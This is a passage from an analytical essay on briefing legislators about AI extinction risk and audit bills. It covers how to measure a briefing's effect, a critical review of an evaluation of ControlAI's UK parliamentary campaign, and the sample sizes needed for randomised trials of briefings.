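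The case for requiring outside audits before release is that companies have a financial reason to release models quickly, and nobody else can check their claims. The case against is that auditors may approve a dangerous model or delay a harmless one, and small companies may be unable to afford audits.

Prepared by: name, employer, main funders and any position on the bill.

The page gives no probability of extinction because none of its rows depends on one. The third row may matter most, since an audit just before release would have come too late to prevent the July break-in. Before using the page, the briefer can show it to one person who supports audits and one who opposes them, and ask whether it states each view fairly.

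### What to measure afterwards

A friendly meeting is poor evidence of success. García Martínez and Wasil noticed that staffers never say a meeting wasted their time. A reader of *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk* commented that offices hire many staffers for their skill at pretending to listen. Wasil paid more attention to what people did afterwards, such as sending him drafts or introducing him to colleagues. About one office in ten was seriously considering work on AI legislation, and he met about four staffers who cared a lot about extinction risk and could help move a bill forward. He thinks most of the value of his trip came from finding them.

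| Measure | How to check it | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | A week later, ask for two facts from the page | People can repeat a fact they don't understand |
| Understanding | Ask whether the bill would cover a case that the meeting did not discuss | Someone has to write and mark the questions |
| Stating the opposing view | Ask for the best case against the person's own position, and have someone who holds that view mark it | A skilled debater may do well while knowing little |
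| Action | Look for questions in hearings, amendments, letters and votes | The member may have acted for other reasons |

A briefer could adapt the questions from *AI-Voyager* (2026), a study of chatbots that help people explore proposed laws. After each task, the researchers asked participants what the law was about, what two of its important provisions were, and whom it might affect and how. For the audit bill, a briefer could add, "Would it have prevented the Hugging Face break-in?" The answers are more informative if the person marking them doesn't know who attended a briefing.

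The best check on whether a briefing was neutral is whether the legislator can state the opposing view. Both groups in the Forecasting Research Institute's study could state each other's view and still disagreed. A legislator who can do the same has understood the dispute, even if the briefer dislikes how they vote.

Action takes longer to judge. Wagstaff helped develop a bill on teaching consumers about AI, which Senators Mark Kelly and Mike Rounds introduced in July 2024. The bill had to be reintroduced in May 2025, combined with another bill, because a new Congress had begun. Green-Lowe reports that three senior offices accepted his group's edits to their bills, but none of the bills passed. He would not name the offices, so outsiders cannot check how much the edits mattered.

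### The evaluation of ControlAI

lgonza and a co-author carried out the most detailed assessment of a campaign to brief legislators on AI. They found that 125 British parliamentarians had signed ControlAI's statement by 5 May 2026, sixteen months after it began approaching them. About three employees worked on this, and they held more than 160 meetings. Among parliamentarians who had not already signed, 48.5% did so after a meeting.

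Both evaluators belong to the Torchbearer Community, which some of ControlAI's staff founded, and they acknowledge the conflict of interest. ControlAI supplied the figures and was able to comment on a draft.

To judge whether 125 signatures was a lot, they compared ControlAI with eight other British campaigns, which they chose for variety and describe as relatively successful. The last column of the table uses their figures for ControlAI and three of the others.

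| Campaign | Supporters | Time | Staff who worked on Parliament | Supporters per employee per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | 125 parliamentarians | 16 months | About 3 | About 31 |
| Zero Hour (climate and nature bill) | 246 parliamentarians | About 5.5 years | 1–2 | 22–45 |
| People's Pledge (referendum on the European Union) | 87 MPs | About 12 months | 3–5 | 17–29 |
| Friends of the Earth's Big Ask (climate law) | 412 MPs | 3.5 years | 10–20 | 6–12 |

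lgonza and the co-author conclude that ControlAI won more supporters per employee than Zero Hour did. That depends on whether Zero Hour had one such employee or two, and their own estimate allows for either. The comparison of speed also depends on whom they count. Of ControlAI's supporters, 32 sat in the Scottish, Welsh or Northern Irish legislatures, and about half of the other 93 were in the House of Lords. That leaves roughly 46 MPs, or 35 a year, while the People's Pledge recruited 87 MPs in a year.

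The evaluators also say that ControlAI had none of the advantages the other campaigns began with, including public support. But ControlAI's own poll found that 79% of people in Britain wanted an AI regulator, the government had promised regulation, and the campaign could cite the famous names on the 2023 statement. ControlAI did start without contacts in Parliament, and extinction from AI was a much less familiar subject than climate change.

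The biggest gap concerns self-selection, because lgonza and the co-author don't report how many parliamentarians ignored or declined an invitation. Britain has about 1,400 parliamentarians, so 160 meetings could have reached at most 11% of them, and those who came may already have been worried about AI. The evaluation doesn't show whether briefing the other 1,240 would bring in closer to 600 signatures, as it would if the 48.5% rate held, or closer to 62, as it would if only 5% signed.

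The evaluators acknowledge that some signatories might have reached the same view without a briefing. They still consider ControlAI the main cause, because they found no other country where so many legislators had publicly acknowledged the risk of extinction from superintelligence. But Britain also differed from other countries in ways unrelated to ControlAI, such as hosting the first international summit on AI safety in 2023.

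A signature may also lead to little further action. In early 2026, a critic commenting on *The spectre haunting the AI safety community*, an essay defending ControlAI's approach, looked up five of the MPs who had signed and found that only one had spoken about superintelligence. The critic added that 33 MPs had signed a motion on chatbots that February, so a few dozen names on a statement critical of AI might not be unusual. The essay's author replied that the campaign had proved wrong the experts who said politicians would not listen to talk of extinction, and mentioned two debates in the House of Lords. Five MPs are too few to settle the matter, but anyone could repeat the search for all the signatories.

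Some supporters have done more than sign. With ControlAI's help, the Labour MP Alex Sobel drafted an amendment that would let ministers shut down data centres or AI models in an emergency. Eleven MPs from three parties co-sponsored it. He also introduced a bill that ControlAI drew up to prevent the development of superintelligence. Out-Law News' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* notes that bills from individual members very rarely become law.

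The evaluation is good evidence that three people can persuade dozens of parliamentarians to sign a statement about extinction. It is weaker evidence that the briefings changed the parliamentarians' minds, and it did not test what they understood.

### What a proper trial would need

To find out what a briefing teaches, researchers would have to brief a random half of a group and give everyone the same questions. Suppose 30% of people who had no briefing could explain why experts disagree about audits, and a briefing raised that to 45%. The number of people needed in each half is roughly:

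n = (1.96 × √(2m(1 − m)) + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)))² / (q − p)²

Here p is 0.30, q is 0.45 and m is their average, 0.375. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm in either direction to 5% if a briefing makes no difference, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it is real. The calculation gives 163 people in each group, or 326 in total.

About 61% of Congress's 535 voting members would have to agree to sit a test, half of them without having had the briefing. Detecting a smaller effect, such as a rise from 30% to 40%, would take 712 people, more than there are in Congress.

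Congressional staffers are better subjects because there are more of them and they read the briefings anyway. Researchers should assign whole offices to one group or the other, since colleagues talk to each other. If several staffers come from the same office, their answers are likely to be similar, so researchers will need to recruit somewhat more than 326 people.

There are more than 7,300 state legislators, but Jacobson and colleagues got only 129 replies to their emailed survey. By working with a caucus the legislators knew, Zelizer got all 76 in his study to accept a briefing. Researchers could therefore ask bipartisan groups in several states to run the meetings.

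Zelizer's design, in which each legislator heard about only some of the bills, also needs fewer people. For AI, researchers could write eight short briefings, give each staffer four at random and ask about all eight. Sixty staffers would provide 480 answers. These would be less informative than answers from 480 different people, but differences between well-informed and badly informed staffers would largely cancel out.

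Few offices will volunteer for a study if half of them get no briefing. Researchers can instead promise every office a briefing and randomly assign each one to answer the questions either a week before it or a week after.

A campaign can run a trial of its briefings without testing the people it briefs. ControlAI could have listed all 1,400 or so British parliamentarians, invited a random half first, and used the official records to count how many in each half spoke about AI risk over the next six months. Counting everyone it invited, including those who refused, would have kept self-selection from biasing the comparison. Detecting a rise from 5% to 10% in the share who spoke takes about 435 people in each half, and ControlAI would have had about 700. The main difficulty is that supporters would pass the arguments on to some colleagues still waiting for an invitation, so the trial would probably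 understate the effect of the briefings.
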